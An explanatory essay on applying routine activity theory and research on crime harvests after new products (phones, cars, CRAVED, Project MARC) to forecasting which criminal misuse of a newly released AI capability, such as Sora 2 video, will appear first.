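# Predicting Which Misuse of a New AI Capability Will Appear First

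## What does routine activity theory say causes crime?

The American sociologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson published routine activity theory in 1979. They argued that a crime happens when a motivated offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is there to prevent it. A motivated offender is anyone willing to commit an offence if the chance arises. A suitable target is a person or thing that an offender finds valuable, reachable and easy to exploit. A capable guardian is any person, organisation or device whose presence or action makes the offence less likely. The theory is named for its claim that ordinary habits, such as going out to work or leaving a house empty in the daytime, govern how often these conditions coincide. Criminologists first used it to explain burglary, car theft and street robbery, and later applied it to crime on the internet.

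Routine activity theory deals with opportunities more than with character, so it may help with a practical problem in AI. When a developer puts out a model that can copy a voice or write working software, some people will misuse it, and developers, police and banks want to know which misuse to prepare for. A capability release is the moment when people outside the developer can first use such an ability, through an app, a paid interface or downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A release probably has little effect on how many people want to defraud or humiliate somebody, but it changes what they can do, whom they can reach, and whether the old protections still work.

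### The rise in crime after 1947

Cohen and Felson opened *Social Change and Crime Rate Trends* (1979) with a puzzle that a US national commission on violence had posed ten years earlier. Living conditions in American cities had improved during the 1960s. Unemployment fell, and the number of city dwellers below the poverty line dropped from 11.3 million to 8.3 million between 1959 and 1967. Theories that attributed crime to poverty and unemployment implied that crime should have fallen too, but police figures show that the robbery rate rose by 263% and the burglary rate by 200% between 1960 and 1975. The increase slowed in the 1970s, when the country went through recessions.

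Their answer was that prosperity had changed how Americans lived. More married women took paid jobs, more adults lived alone, people travelled more, and homes held more things worth stealing. Census interviewers making their first call at eight in the morning found almost 50% more homes empty in 1971 than in 1960. Burglary shifted as this would suggest. Daytime burglaries of homes rose from 16% to 33% of all burglaries, while burglaries of business premises fell from 60% to 36%.

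To test the idea on national figures, Cohen and Felson constructed the household activity ratio, an estimate of the share of households whose way of life left them most exposed:

household activity ratio = (married women in the labour force whose husbands live with them + households without a married couple) ÷ all households

A home with a working wife was likely to be empty during the working day. A household without a married couple, such as a person living alone, a single parent or two flatmates, usually had fewer adults to watch the home, and its members spent more time among strangers. Each household also owned its own television and car, so more households meant more goods to steal. If a town has 100 households, 30 without a married couple and 28 with a married couple in which the wife works, the ratio is (30 + 28) ÷ 100, or 0.58.

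Cohen and Felson then regressed the yearly US rates of homicide, rape, aggravated assault, robbery and burglary on this ratio for 1947 to 1974, controlling for the unemployment rate and the proportion of the population aged 15 to 24. The ratio had a positive and statistically significant relation to all five. This evidence is only suggestive, because the test has 28 yearly observations from one country, over a period when many things rose together, and the ratio is only a proxy for empty houses and exposed people. The relation also failed to hold in the 1990s, when American households kept dispersing but crime fell steeply. Defenders of the theory have to attribute the difference to better guardianship, such as car immobilisers and alarms.

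### Why the elements multiply

The 1979 paper covers direct-contact predatory crime, in which an offender intentionally takes or damages another's person or property and comes into physical contact with the victim or the object. Such a crime cannot happen if any one element is missing. For example, a thief steals nothing on a street where the houses contain nothing to take or where every owner is at home.

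That is why the elements multiply. Cohen and Felson did not write the relation as a formula, but a simple version would be:

expected crimes ∝ O × T × (1 − G)

Here O is the number of motivated offenders, T is the number of suitable targets they come across, and G is the chance that a capable guardian is present at a given encounter. If any of the three factors is zero, the product is zero. If the factors were added instead, a large supply of offenders could make up for a complete lack of targets, which makes no sense for theft. Multiplication also means that modest changes in daily life can produce a crime wave, a consequence Cohen and Felson relied on. If the number of suitable targets and the share of encounters without a guardian each rise by half, crime goes up by 125% (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25), although no one has become more inclined to steal.

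Cohen and Felson took the supply of people inclined to crime as given. They did not deny that upbringing, poverty or temperament matter, but they wanted to see how much of the trend they could explain without them. *Online behaviour, life stressors and profit-motivated cybercrime victimisation* (2023), a report from the Australian Institute of Criminology, lists the inability to explain why particular people want to offend among the theory's limitations. This matters less for a forecast about AI, because the 1979 definition of a likely offender includes both the inclination to commit a crime and the ability to carry it out, and a capability release acts mainly on ability. Cohen and Felson had already noticed that inventions meant for lawful use, such as cars, small power tools and telephones, help offenders work more effectively and also help people protect themselves.

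### What makes a target suitable

Cohen and Felson broke suitability into four properties. Value is how much an offender wants the target, for money or for what it symbolises. Inertia is whatever makes the target hard to carry off or overpower, such as an object's weight and size, the lock that holds it, or a person's ability to fight back. Visibility is whether offenders can see the target or know that it exists, and access is how easily they can reach it and get away.

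Their main illustration was household goods. They compared the value of property stolen in 1975 with consumer spending on the same kinds of goods that year. For every $100 spent on cars and car parts, thieves took $26.44 worth. The figure was $6.82 for electronic appliances, 12 cents for furniture and other household durables, and 8 cents for goods such as food and clothing. Thieves can drive cars away, and electronic goods are expensive for their weight. Electronics had also been getting lighter, since the lightest television in the Sears catalogue weighed 38 pounds in 1960 and 15 pounds in 1970. An improvement that customers wanted also helped burglars, an idea that led to later work on crime harvests, the waves of crime that follow a new product sold without protection against it.

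Critics object that the explanation is circular unless someone scores the four properties before the theft, since anyone can call a target suitable once it has been stolen. The television example at least shows that scoring beforehand is possible, because a television's weight and price are known before the burglary.

### Handlers, managers and guardians

In the 1979 version of the theory, a guardian was anyone whose presence put offenders off, such as a neighbour, a passer-by or a person at home. Felson's 1995 paper, *Those Who Discourage Crime*, describes two later additions. Felson contributed the handler, a person with an emotional hold over the potential offender, typically a parent. He took this from the criminologist Travis Hirschi's control theory, in which social bonds keep people from crime, and added that a bond restrains someone only where others can recognise them. A teenager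 can therefore escape a handler's influence by driving to a part of the city where nobody knows them. The criminologist John Eck contributed place managers, the people who run a place, such as landlords, doormen and bar owners. His study of drug markets showed how much depends on them. So an offender has to get away from handlers and find a target without guardians in a place where the manager does not interfere.

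Felson then sorted people in all three roles by how strongly they feel responsible, from those with personal ties down to strangers. The examples below are his.

| Responsibility | Guardian of a target | Handler of an offender | Manager of a place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | Student watching their own bag | Father making sure his son gets home on time | Homeowner watching the house |
| Assigned by a job | Clerk at the jewellery counter | School principal sending truants back to class | Doorman or building superintendent |
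| Diffuse, part of no one's job in particular | Accountant asking a loiterer "May I help you?" | School secretary stopping pupils who sneak out | Hotel maid turning back a trespasser |
| General | Bystander near a shoplifter | Stranger in a mall persuading truants to return | Customer whose presence makes a car park safer |

He expected discouragement to weaken from the top row to the bottom, but writers disagree about how much the strangers in the bottom row discourage crime. The urban writers Jane Jacobs and Oscar Newman had great confidence in strangers, whereas the criminologists Pat Mayhew and Ronald Clarke had more in employees, who can lose their jobs if they look away. Mayhew also found that in a crowd each bystander leaves the matter to the others. In *On preventive guardianship*, Elffers (2023) argues that a stranger's presence is often enough, and that the split into handler, manager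 and a narrower guardian concerned with one concrete target has drawn attention away from strangers. For AI, the broad meaning of guardian remains useful because it can include a bank's fraud filter or a phone company's blocking software. The manager is then whoever controls the place or service where the offence happens, such as a social media platform or the company that runs a model.

Eck (2003), in *Police Problems*, centred his explanation on managers, handlers and guardians, whom he called controllers. Offenders and targets often meet without incident, he argued, and a lasting crime problem arises where they meet repeatedly and controllers fail to act. He described this process as a set of feedback loops, in which a successful crime encourages the offender to try again but also alerts the victim, the guardian and the manager, who ought to make the next attempt harder. This correction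 fails when controllers do not learn of the offence, choose not to act, or cannot act effectively. All three failures are easy to imagine after a capability release. For example, a company that publishes a model's weights does not see what users do with their copies and cannot switch them off.

### Crime without a meeting place

Routine activity theory assumes that offenders and targets meet somewhere. The most serious theoretical challenge to using it online comes from the criminologist Majid Yar (2005), who examined what it assumes about space and time. Cohen and Felson drew on human ecology, the study of how people distribute themselves over territory and follow daily rhythms. Burglars live some distance from the houses they rob, offices empty at six, and bars fill at ten. Online, every account is about equally near every other, and somebody is always awake. If there is no distance and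 no closing time, a criminologist cannot point to the places and hours where offenders and targets converge, and routines explain much less. Yar concluded that some of the theory's core concepts carry over to the internet, but that the differences between the physical and online worlds limit its usefulness.

The reply grew out of Eck and Clarke's classification of police problems, which separated common problems, in which offenders come into contact with their targets, from system problems, in which they do not have to. Eck's examples of system problems were a destructive computer virus and a series of mail bombings. In such cases, a system such as the internet or the post takes the place of the street or the building. Reyns, Henson and Fisher (2011), in *Being Pursued Online*, built on this to adapt the theory to cyberstalking. Offender and victim need not be present at the same moment either,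 since a threat sent at night can wait in an inbox until morning. Felson himself holds, according to *Cyberharassment Victimization on Three Continents*, that online crime follows the same principles as crime in the physical world even when the parties never share a place and time.

The reply seems right but incomplete. A network does put an offender in reach of a target, and its owners can watch it, close accounts and slow messages down. But the reply does not restore the role of geography. A theorist of online crime has to explain why an offence involves a particular platform, kind of account and kind of content, rather than a particular street and hour as with burglary. AI misuse often involves two such systems, the service or program with which an offender makes something and the channel that carries it to the victim, and they may have different managers.

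*The Enforcement of Intimate Image Offences and the Effectiveness of Victim Services*, a recent study from Taiwan, shows how this works when the target is a picture. Digital images persist, take almost no effort to copy, and often sit behind weak default privacy settings on platforms that do little to verify users' identities. These features correspond to inertia, access and management. The study also warns, in a point that applies to the theory generally, that describing what exposes people to crime should not turn into listing what they did wrong.

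### What victim surveys found

Researchers have mostly tested the online version of the theory by asking people about their habits and the crimes they have suffered. One of the larger tests, Leukfeldt and Yar's *Applying routine activity theory to cybercrime* (2016), examined six kinds of cybercrime in a sample of 9,161 people. Visibility clearly played a role in victimization. Accessibility and personal guardianship, such as a person's own awareness of risk, had effects that varied from crime to crime. Value and technical guardianship, such as antivirus software, had almost no effect.

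Other work also finds that visibility matters, but hours spent online are a poor measure of it, according to both *Routine citizen Internet practices and cyber victimization*, a survey across Virginia, and *A Systematic Literature Review of Routine Activity Theory's Applicability in Cybercrimes* (Ahmad and Thurasamy, 2022), which covered 24 papers. What people do online matters more. In the reviewed studies, online shopping and banking went with a higher risk of both hacking and fraud, and downloading media went with a higher risk of malware. Posting photographs, phone numbers and addresses mostly did not predict victimisation, perhaps because phishers work from bulk lists of stolen addresses and do not browse profiles. The link between disclosure and harm is also unsettled for harassment and other interpersonal offences. *Online Self-Disclosure of Personal Information and Interpersonal Cybervictimization*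 (2026), a meta-analysis, attributes the conflicting findings of earlier studies to inconsistent definitions and measures.

Survey findings on guardianship seem to fit the theory worst. Reyns (2015) found in a Canadian national survey that people who took more protective measures online suffered more phishing, hacking and malware. Huber, Pospisil and colleagues (2025), in *Cybercrime Victimisation and Categorization*, found the same pattern in a representative survey of Austria. The most likely explanation is that people buy protection after an attack. Ahmad and Thurasamy describe a Dutch study that followed respondents over time and found that earlier victimisation did lead to more guardianship, but that the added guardianship did not reduce later victimisation. Timing alone therefore cannot reconcile the findings with the theory. Antivirus software may offer little protection against a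 new virus or a convincing lie.

Pooling the studies has not settled the question. *Cyber-Routine Activities Theory and Cybercrime Victimization*, a 2017 conference abstract covering 88 studies, reported significant effects for both digital guardianship and online lifestyle but did not say how large they were. Low self-control is a rival explanation. *Self-control and victimization*, a meta-analysis of 66 studies, found that it is a modest but consistent predictor of becoming a victim, and a stronger one for offences without physical contact. The effect shrinks once researchers account for risky behaviour, so low self-control probably raises the risk partly by increasing exposure, as routine activity theorists would expect.

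These results are useful for forecasting, but only to a point, because the surveys compare people who face the same crime to find out who falls victim, while a forecaster compares crimes to predict which will come first with a new AI capability. Income may do little to predict who gets a phishing email, because the sender writes to everyone, but money may still be why phishing exists. Automation makes a victim's income matter even less. Dzuba (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in social engineering*, argues that AI cuts the effort of finding and deceiving each victim, which makes even small frauds worth attempting. Likewise, the failure of antivirus software is evidence about what individuals can do to protect themselves, but very weak evidence about managers, whom these surveys hardly measure.

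### Three meanings of "first"

A claim that one misuse came before another can refer to at least three things: the first documented case, the start of misuse at scale (when it is frequent enough for platforms, police or researchers to count), or the first large loss. These may be decades apart. The first documented case of ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until they pay, was in 1989, when the biologist Joseph Popp posted some 20,000 infected floppy disks. The program on them demanded $189, payable to a post office box in Panama. Little came of it for years, because collecting money by post was slow and made the criminal easy to trace. Ransomware became a steady trade only around 2013, when a program called CryptoLocker demanded payment in bitcoin. A single attack can cause large losses. The 2017 WannaCry attack cost England's National Health Service £92 million,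 by the health department's own estimate.

The first appearance of a misuse requires only one willing person, one victim, and somebody who notices and records it. Its date is therefore easier to establish than that of misuse at scale or first large losses, but it also depends more on chance. A researcher's demonstration on a consenting volunteer does not count, because the volunteer is not a victim. The date of misuse at scale depends on who counts the cases, and some victims, such as people ashamed of having been deceived, rarely come forward. First large losses are the earliest cases or yearly totals big enough to force banks, courts or governments to respond. They depend heavily on the value of the target and can occur before a misuse is common, since one well-chosen company is enough to produce them.

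Cohen and Felson were explaining crime rates, so their theory applies most directly to misuse at scale. It is a weaker guide to when a misuse first appears, because one unusual offender can act before others do, and it helps predict large losses mainly through the value of the target. If a forecaster doesn't specify which of these three events they are predicting, the forecast is hard to prove wrong, because one date or another will usually fit.

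## How have criminologists predicted the crimes that follow a new product?

In the 1990s, British and American criminologists began to ask which new consumer goods thieves would want, and whether manufacturers could protect those goods before they went on sale. The criminologists worked from properties anyone could check at launch, such as a product's weight, price and resale value. People were therefore forecasting misuse from a technology's properties before generative AI existed, and some of the early forecasts are now old enough to check.

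### Crime harvests

In *Hot Products*, a report for Britain's Home Office, Clarke (1999) credited the criminologists Ken Pease and Paul Ekblom with describing the usual sequence. A company launches a product with little thought for crime, offenders discover how to steal or exploit it, and the company adds protection only after offenders have reaped a crime harvest. If the protection works, crime then falls. One of Pease's examples was the Penny Black, a postage stamp that Britain introduced in 1840. Post offices cancelled it with red ink, which people washed off to reuse the stamp. A year later the Penny Red replaced it, with a black cancellation that nobody could remove.

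Mobile phones led to two waves of crime that ended differently. The first was cloning, in which criminals copied the identifying codes of customers' phones into other handsets and made calls without paying. *Definition of final crime risk assessment mechanism* (Armitage, Clarke and colleagues, 2007) reports that cloning cost American phone companies more than $800 million in 1995. The companies changed their systems, and by December 1999 cloning had all but disappeared. Subscription fraud, in which people open accounts under false names, did not surge in its place. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, an American research centre, suggests this was because organised criminals could not easily open false accounts in bulk, as they could clone phones.

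The second wave of crime was theft of the phones themselves. The British Crime Survey, a national survey of victims, found that mobile phones were involved in 1.0% of thefts of personal property in 1996 and 2.1% in 1998. The main defence was blacklisting, in which a network refuses to connect a handset whose unique serial number has been reported stolen. The industry has had an international database for this since 1996, but Farrell (2015), in *Preventing phone theft and robbery*, noted that only eight countries had connected all their networks to it by 2012. Thieves could evade blacklisting by selling phones abroad or reprogramming them with new serial numbers. Britain outlawed reprogramming in 2002, yet one study estimated that at least 5% of the phones in use there had false numbers. In the United States, the magazine Consumer Reports estimated that 1.6 million people had smartphones stolen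 in 2012 and 3.1 million in 2013. *Tackling device theft* (2025), by the industry's trade body, GSMA, still describes the problem as pervasive.

Farrell argues that the difference arises because phone companies paid for cloning, whereas customers pay for stolen handsets. The manufacturer may even sell the victim a replacement, and the network can earn money from both phones. This seems right, so a forecaster estimating how long a crime harvest will last should consider who bears the loss as well as how hard the fix is.

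Cars followed the sequence more fully. Inventors were offering devices to prevent joyriding by 1910, but car theft rose quickly from the 1960s to the 1980s, and manufacturers tended to blame careless owners. In 1992 the British Home Secretary threatened to name the most stolen models, and the Home Office published its first Car Theft Index. The European Union then required every new car sold from October 1998 to have an electronic immobiliser, which stops the engine from starting unless it receives a code from a chip in the key. Australia followed in July 2001. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Regulating crime prevention design into consumer products* collects the Australian comparisons, in which a "standard" immobiliser means one that meets the national specification.

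| Thefts per 10,000 registered cars | Standard immobiliser | Other immobiliser | No immobiliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars first registered after 1991, thefts in 2000 | 29.0 | 52.8 | 47.8 |
| Cars under 10 years old, thefts in 2006 | 20.5 | 34.8 | 32.5 |
| Older cars in Western Australia, average age about 15 | 73.8 | not given | 109.9 |

Cars with the standard device had theft rates 33% to 39% lower than cars with no immobiliser, while other immobilisers made no visible difference. The first two rows mix different kinds of car. The third compares cars of similar age, but the owners with the device had volunteered to install it and may have been more careful in other ways. Fifteen of 16 studies in four countries also found that immobilisers reduced theft, and Farrell reports that car theft has fallen by around three-quarters in many rich countries.

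The fall took years because a rule for new cars does not affect those already on the road. Ten years after the Australian rule, 29% of the country's vehicles still lacked a standard immobiliser. Some theft shifted to older cars, whose owners were less likely to have insurance, but this shift was smaller than the overall reduction. Criminologists call it displacement when offenders who are blocked in one place move to another place, method or target.

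New features can also start another crime harvest. Hertfordshire Constabulary, an English police force, warns drivers about relay theft, in which thieves boost the signal from a keyless entry fob to get into a car. Tracker (2025), a company that sells devices for locating stolen cars, reported that 97% of the vehicles it recovered in 2024 had been taken without the fob. That figure covers only its own customers, so the national share may differ. The electronic devices used in these thefts were already easy to buy when the UK government introduced a bill to ban them in February 2025.

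### When theft should peak

Felson and Clarke (1998), in *Opportunity Makes the Thief*, divided the life of a mass-produced product into four stages. In the innovation stage, the product is expensive and awkward and interests few people, so thieves mostly ignore it. Few people wanted the first home video recorders, for example, because there were few films to play on them. In the growth stage, the product becomes cheaper, lighter and easier to use, and theft accelerates. In the mass market stage, many more people own one and theft becomes widespread. In the saturation stage, nearly everyone who wants the product has it, the price is low, and theft declines. Theft should therefore peak in the two middle stages.

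Theft declines because the resale price falls. A thief told the researcher Mike Sutton that a stolen video recorder had once fetched £70 to £80, but only £15 or £20 seven years later, when a new one cost £70 to £80 in the shops. Clarke added that the curve probably varies by product. Thieves may be slow to learn what to do with a completely new product, but theft of it could eventually reach a high peak. Theft of an improved version of a familiar product may rise sooner and peak lower.

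Clarke called these ideas speculations, and one of Felson and Clarke's forecasts shows why. In 1998 they wrote that laptop theft was high and would fall to about the level of pocket calculator theft once most people could afford a laptop. Twelve years later, according to the Australian Institute of Criminology, burglars in New South Wales took a laptop in 26% of the home burglaries in which police recorded a stolen object, compared with 14.6% for mobile phones and 10.8% for televisions. Felson and Clarke had identified a lasting target, but their forecast gave no date for the decline, so these figures cannot refute it. The forecast would also have been little help to a business deciding how long to pay for extra security.

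The cycle also needs changing for AI because it describes the theft of products. A cheap calculator is safe on a desk because nobody will pay for a stolen one. A tool for committing crime becomes more useful to offenders as it gets cheaper, so market saturation is no reason to expect misuse to decline.

### The CRAVED list

In 1979, Cohen and Felson listed four properties that make a target suitable for predatory crime of any kind. These properties mostly concern the moment of the offence. Clarke wanted a list for theft alone that also covered what thieves want and what they do with the goods afterwards. He proposed six properties, with the acronym CRAVED: concealable, removable, available, valuable, enjoyable and disposable.

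A concealable item is easy to hide during the theft and does not attract attention later. Car thieves seldom steal a Rolls-Royce for their own use, because neighbours would notice it parked outside. A theft can also be concealed from the victim, as when someone takes one coin from a full purse. Removable items are easy to carry away. Pease's example was the silver that California mine owners shipped by wagon and train, which robbers kept attacking until the owners cast the silver in 600-pound lumps.

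Neither property works the same way for software. Someone who copies a file carries nothing away and leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. Nearly every file would get full marks for both properties, so they don't help distinguish likely targets from unlikely ones. Concealment still matters in another sense, because offenders need to hide their identities, and a fraud works only until the victim recognises it.

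Availability applies well to online crime. In Clarke's account, nobody could steal cars before cars existed, older cars are at more risk partly because their owners more often live near offenders and park on the street, and a burglar is more likely to take jewellery that is in plain view. The online equivalents are whether a kind of data or account exists, whether strangers can reach it, and whether they can find a particular person's data or account.

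Value also carries over, but it depends on the offender. A joyrider wants a fast car, while a thief who sells parts may prefer a five-year-old one whose parts are worth more than the whole vehicle. Enjoyable goods are pleasant to own or use. Burglars take televisions and video recorders but leave microwave ovens and food processors that are just as valuable and easy to reach. Enjoyability matters for games, films and pictures, but hardly at all for bank details, which nobody wants for their own sake.

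Disposable goods are easy to sell. Clarke thought the whole list helps explain which products thieves steal, but that ease of sale mainly determines how many they steal, since someone who lives by theft has to sell the goods. In one American case, police posing as buyers of stolen cars seem to have increased car theft in the surrounding area. For software, disposal means finding a buyer for stolen data or a safe way to receive a victim's money. Ransomware criminals lacked a safe way to receive money for years. A thief can sell a copied file many times, unlike a stolen car.

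Newman and Clarke later applied CRAVED to information, which they regarded as a main ingredient of everything sold online. CRAVED fits an AI model less well, because offenders mostly use the model as a tool against something else, much as vandals use spray paint. Scoring the model would help predict whether people will steal or leak it. To predict how offenders will use it, a forecaster has to score the money, accounts, images or reputations it helps them reach.

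The best test of the list on actual thefts is *Understanding Shoplifting of Fast-Moving Consumer Goods*, which used a year of records on 7,468 products in 204 American supermarkets. The retailer took unusual care to separate shoplifting from other losses. As Clarke expected, shoplifters more often took products that were concealable, valuable, enjoyable and disposable. They also more often took products that were less available, which he did not expect. This may be partly because shops put goods they know to be at risk behind a counter or in a locked case, so low availability can be a result of theft.

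The CRAVED properties can also conflict. New luxury cars are more valuable and enjoyable than old family cars, but the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing points out that they are scarcer, better secured and easier to spot. CRAVED has no rule for how much each property should count.

### Scoring products before they are sold

Project MARC, a two-year programme with European Union funding, tried to supply such a rule. It aimed to produce a score that a manufacturer could calculate from a prototype, because changing a design after launch is expensive. *Predicting and Preventing The Theft Of Electronic Products* (Armitage and Pease, 2007) reported the results.

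The project began with two checklists Clarke and Newman proposed in 2002. The first measured vulnerability on a scale from 0 to 21. For example, a product received two points if a thief could carry it in one hand and one point if it cost at least a day's wages. The second measured security on a scale from 0 to 25. It gave three points for a feature, such as a PIN, that makes the item worthless to a thief. A product passed if its security was adequate for its vulnerability.

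Members of the project's steering group tried the checklists on an Apple iPod and a Fujifilm digital camera and disagreed. Their vulnerability scores ranged from 11 to 18 for the iPod and from 7 to 19 for the camera. The security scores were closer, but only because most people gave both products zero. Some raters had answered as owners and others as thieves or manufacturers. Some took "concealable" to mean easy for a thief to hide, and others took it to mean easy for the owner to keep out of sight.

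The researchers then abandoned the points and asked people in the field. They approached contacts in insurance, law enforcement, consumer associations and manufacturing across Europe, and 22 returned the questionnaire, only two of them from manufacturers. Each respondent rated 15 products, three models each of MP3 player, digital camera, handheld organiser, mobile phone and laptop, as low, medium or high for both vulnerability and security, and gave up to three reasons for each rating. The weight of a factor then depended on how often people mentioned it:

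weight = mentions ÷ (22 respondents × 15 products) × 100

If all 22 respondents had called the same product expensive and no others, the weight for "expensive" would be 22 ÷ 330 × 100, or 6.7.

Armitage and colleagues added up the 22 respondents' ratings, counting low as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, so each product could score from 22 to 66. The average was 54.5 for vulnerability and 30.3 for security, so respondents thought nearly everything was attractive to thieves and poorly protected. Nineteen of the 22 rated the most vulnerable product, a Fujifilm camera, as high, but they disagreed more about the least vulnerable, a Palm organiser, which got nine low ratings, seven medium and six high. Twelve of the 15 products scored between 52 and 59 for vulnerability, so the exercise barely ranked them. The researchers had chosen models that a consumer magazine recommended, and a wider range of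 products, including some that nobody wanted, would probably have produced a clearer order.

The exercise does not show whether the scores matched later thefts, because the products were already in the shops and the researchers compared ratings with one another, not with theft records. The weights therefore show what informed people believed about theft. Armitage and Pease judged the vulnerability checklist good enough as a provisional measure but advised caution about the security checklist. A proper test would score products at launch and later count thefts per unit sold. The Home Office's phone theft index covers the second step by adjusting for how common each model is. It ranked the iPhone 4 and 5 as the riskiest, but Project MARC collected its ratings in 2005, before the iPhone existed.

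### Ranking targets and dating crimes

Criminologists in this tradition were good at predicting which kinds of product would attract crime. In 1999, when about one theft in fifty involved a phone, Clarke named mobile phones and laptops as sources of theft waves. Both remained common targets for many years. He and his colleagues also foresaw that manufacturers would tend to act late unless somebody made them pay for the crime, and the record of phones and cars supports this.

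It was much weaker at predicting timing. A ranking depends on properties that change slowly, such as size and usefulness, but a date also depends on when prices fall, when buyers appear and how fast offenders learn. News can speed up that learning. Clarke thought press stories about a simple way to get cash out of new ticket machines on the London Underground had probably encouraged more people to try it. He also admitted that criminologists had done little research on how a product's risk changes over time. Expert rankings of AI crime can also leave out timing. Greatrix's *AI enabled future crime* describes a University College London workshop that ranked 20 crimes by level of concern, not by expected date.

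A forecast can also be hard to check because people may act on it. In 2008 Farrell and a colleague predicted that contactless payment by phone would bring a crime harvest. The following year the British phone industry announced precautions, including PIN codes for all but very small payments and automatic detection of several payments in quick succession. Jacques (2010), in *Innovations to tackle mobile fraud*, reported that the Home Office had also commissioned prototypes to secure phones before contactless payment became widespread. One of them locked the phone when someone took it away from its owner. If fraud then stayed low, the prediction might have been wrong, or the industry might have acted on it in time.

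## How is a forecast for a new AI capability put together?

Because CRAVED fits AI models poorly, a forecaster has to score the offences that a model might assist. The forecaster lists the offences, asks the same few questions about each, ranks them, and writes down a dated prediction that could be proved wrong. The questions come from routine activity theory.

### Listing and ranking the offences

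A forecast starts with a list of possible offences, because a forecaster cannot rank one that nobody thought of. Goldstein and Sastry (2024) call this step Stage 0 in *The PPOu Framework*, a method for judging how likely people are to misuse an AI system. They suggest asking experts in different fields, studying how people misused earlier or related systems, going through published lists of risks, noting what worries policymakers, and looking for weak points in high-risk systems. Earlier misuse is probably the best starting point, because it shows that some people already want to commit the offence.

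A new AI capability rarely makes every part of a crime easier. The UK AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* describes an approach that identifies areas of criminal use and then finds the stages where AI would help most. For example, someone who wants to defraud a company with a fake video call still has to learn who approves payments and find a bank account to receive the money. Making the video easier to produce changes little if those other steps were the hard parts.

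The forecaster then asks five questions about each offence. Someone can look up or test the answers to most of them before the release or on the first day.

| Question | What to check |
|---|---|
| How many people already want to commit it? | Police reports, platform removals and forum posts about the same offence done by older methods |
| What skill and money will it take after the release? | The price of access, and how long a beginner needs to produce one usable result |
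| How exposed are its targets? | Whether strangers can reach them, and whether the material needed, such as photographs or recordings, is public |
| Does a failed attempt cost anything? | Whether a refused request leads to a fee, a closed account or a police report |
| Who could stop it, and how soon? | Which organisation has the power, whether its protection works on the first day, and who bears the loss if it doesn't |

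The first question is the hardest to answer with a number. There is some record of people who commit the offence by older methods, but none of people who would commit it if it took no skill, and the second group may be larger after a release. The last question is about the guardian lag, the time between a capability's release and the first effective protection against a particular misuse. Farrell's comparison of phone cloning and phone theft suggests that the lag is likely to be short if the company that could fix the problem also pays for the losses.

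The theory's elements are multiplied together, so the forecaster should multiply their scores. An offence with many willing offenders but an excellent guardian then ranks towards the bottom.

A prediction has to name the event, the evidence that counts, the deadline and the probability. An example is "By 31 October, a news organisation or a platform will document at least one case in which a user of this app obtained money by impersonating a living person (15%)." A vaguer prediction, such as "Criminals will use this model for fraud", can hardly turn out false because it has no deadline. A forecaster who makes many predictions at 15% can later check whether about 15 in 100 came true.

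### What an attempt is worth to the offender

Some of these answers fit into a short calculation:

expected gain per attempt = pV − c − qL

Here p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and V is what success is worth to the offender, whether in money or as the price the offender would put on a laugh or on revenge. c is the cost of the attempt, including time. q is the chance that the attempt brings a penalty, and L is the size of that penalty, such as a lost account, a fine or a prison sentence.

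An attempt is worth making when c is below pV − qL, which is the most an offender can spend on each attempt without expecting to lose. The figures below are invented to show how this limit works.

| Offence | p | V | q | L | Ceiling (pV − qL) | Cost before release | Cost after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake video call to a company's finance office | 0.02 | $50,000 | 0.01 | $60,000 | $400 | $300 | $250 |
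| Insulting video of a famous person | 0.5 | $10 | 0.001 | $100 | $4.90 | $200 | $1 |
| Scam video made for one stranger | 0.001 | $500 | 0.0001 | $1,000 | $0.40 | $200 | $1 |
| Blackmail of someone who knows the offender | 0.05 | $2,000 | 0.02 | $10,000 | −$100 | $200 | $1 |

If all four offences cost the same and that cost fell from a high level, the company fraud would become profitable first, at $400, followed by the insulting video at $4.90 and the scam at 40 cents. The blackmail would never be profitable, even if the attempt were free, because the expected penalty is larger than the expected reward.

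Real costs don't fall evenly, however. In the table, the company fraud was profitable before the release, and cheaper video only raises its expected gain from $100 to $150. The insulting video goes from a loss of $195.10 to a gain of $3.90, and is the only offence the release makes profitable. The scam still loses 60 cents per attempt, and is profitable only if the offender can use one video on many strangers, as spammers do with text. New misuse should therefore appear first where the release removes most of the cost and the penalty is close to nothing, even if each success earns very little. The big frauds are already profitable, so a release is more likely to change how offenders commit them and how often.

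### How long until somebody tries

A second calculation helps with dates. Suppose that M people are able to commit an offence after a release, and that each of them does so at a small daily rate h, independently of the others. Together they commit Mh offences a day on average, so the expected wait for the first one is:

expected wait = 1 ÷ (M × h) days

If a million people can commit an offence and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so on any day, the expected wait is one day. If only a hundred people can, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance, the expected wait is ten days. Members of the smaller group are individually a thousand times more likely to act, but someone in the larger group will probably act first. When anyone can use an app, a casual offence will therefore often appear before a specialist one.

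In a race between these two groups, the crowd comes first with probability 1 ÷ (1 + 0.1), or about 91%, so a forecaster who ranked the two offences correctly would still see the lower-ranked one appear first about one time in eleven. This limits what anyone can learn from a single release.

A million people is a realistic figure. *Dream machine* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sora video app reached a million downloads within five days. If downloads rose evenly from zero, and each person again had a one-in-a-million daily chance of offending, the expected wait would be 2.8 days, because few people could act at the start. Some people who downloaded the app may also have been unable to use it, since it required an invitation code.

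Both formulas are illustrations, not a published model. Nobody can measure h before a release, and people do not act independently, because one popular clip can prompt thousands of imitations. The second formula also gives the date of the act, but a misuse counts as having appeared only when someone notices and records it. The formulas are most useful for judging whether two offences are likely to be days or months apart.

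### Sora 2 on the day of its release

OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025. The model makes realistic video with matching sound from a written request. OpenAI put it into an app with a feed of short clips like TikTok's, which was at first open only to invited users in the United States and Canada. OpenAI closed the product on 26 April 2026. *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the closure to the computing power the product used.

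A forecaster could have learned a lot from the documents OpenAI published on the first day. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) stated that OpenAI would not make videos of public figures from text and would block videos of other real people, unless they had consented through a feature called cameos. Users who wanted to appear in videos recorded their faces and chose whether nobody else, their friends or every user could put them in a clip. According to *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), users could see every video containing their likeness, including other people's drafts, and could delete it or withdraw permission. Every video also carried a visible watermark.

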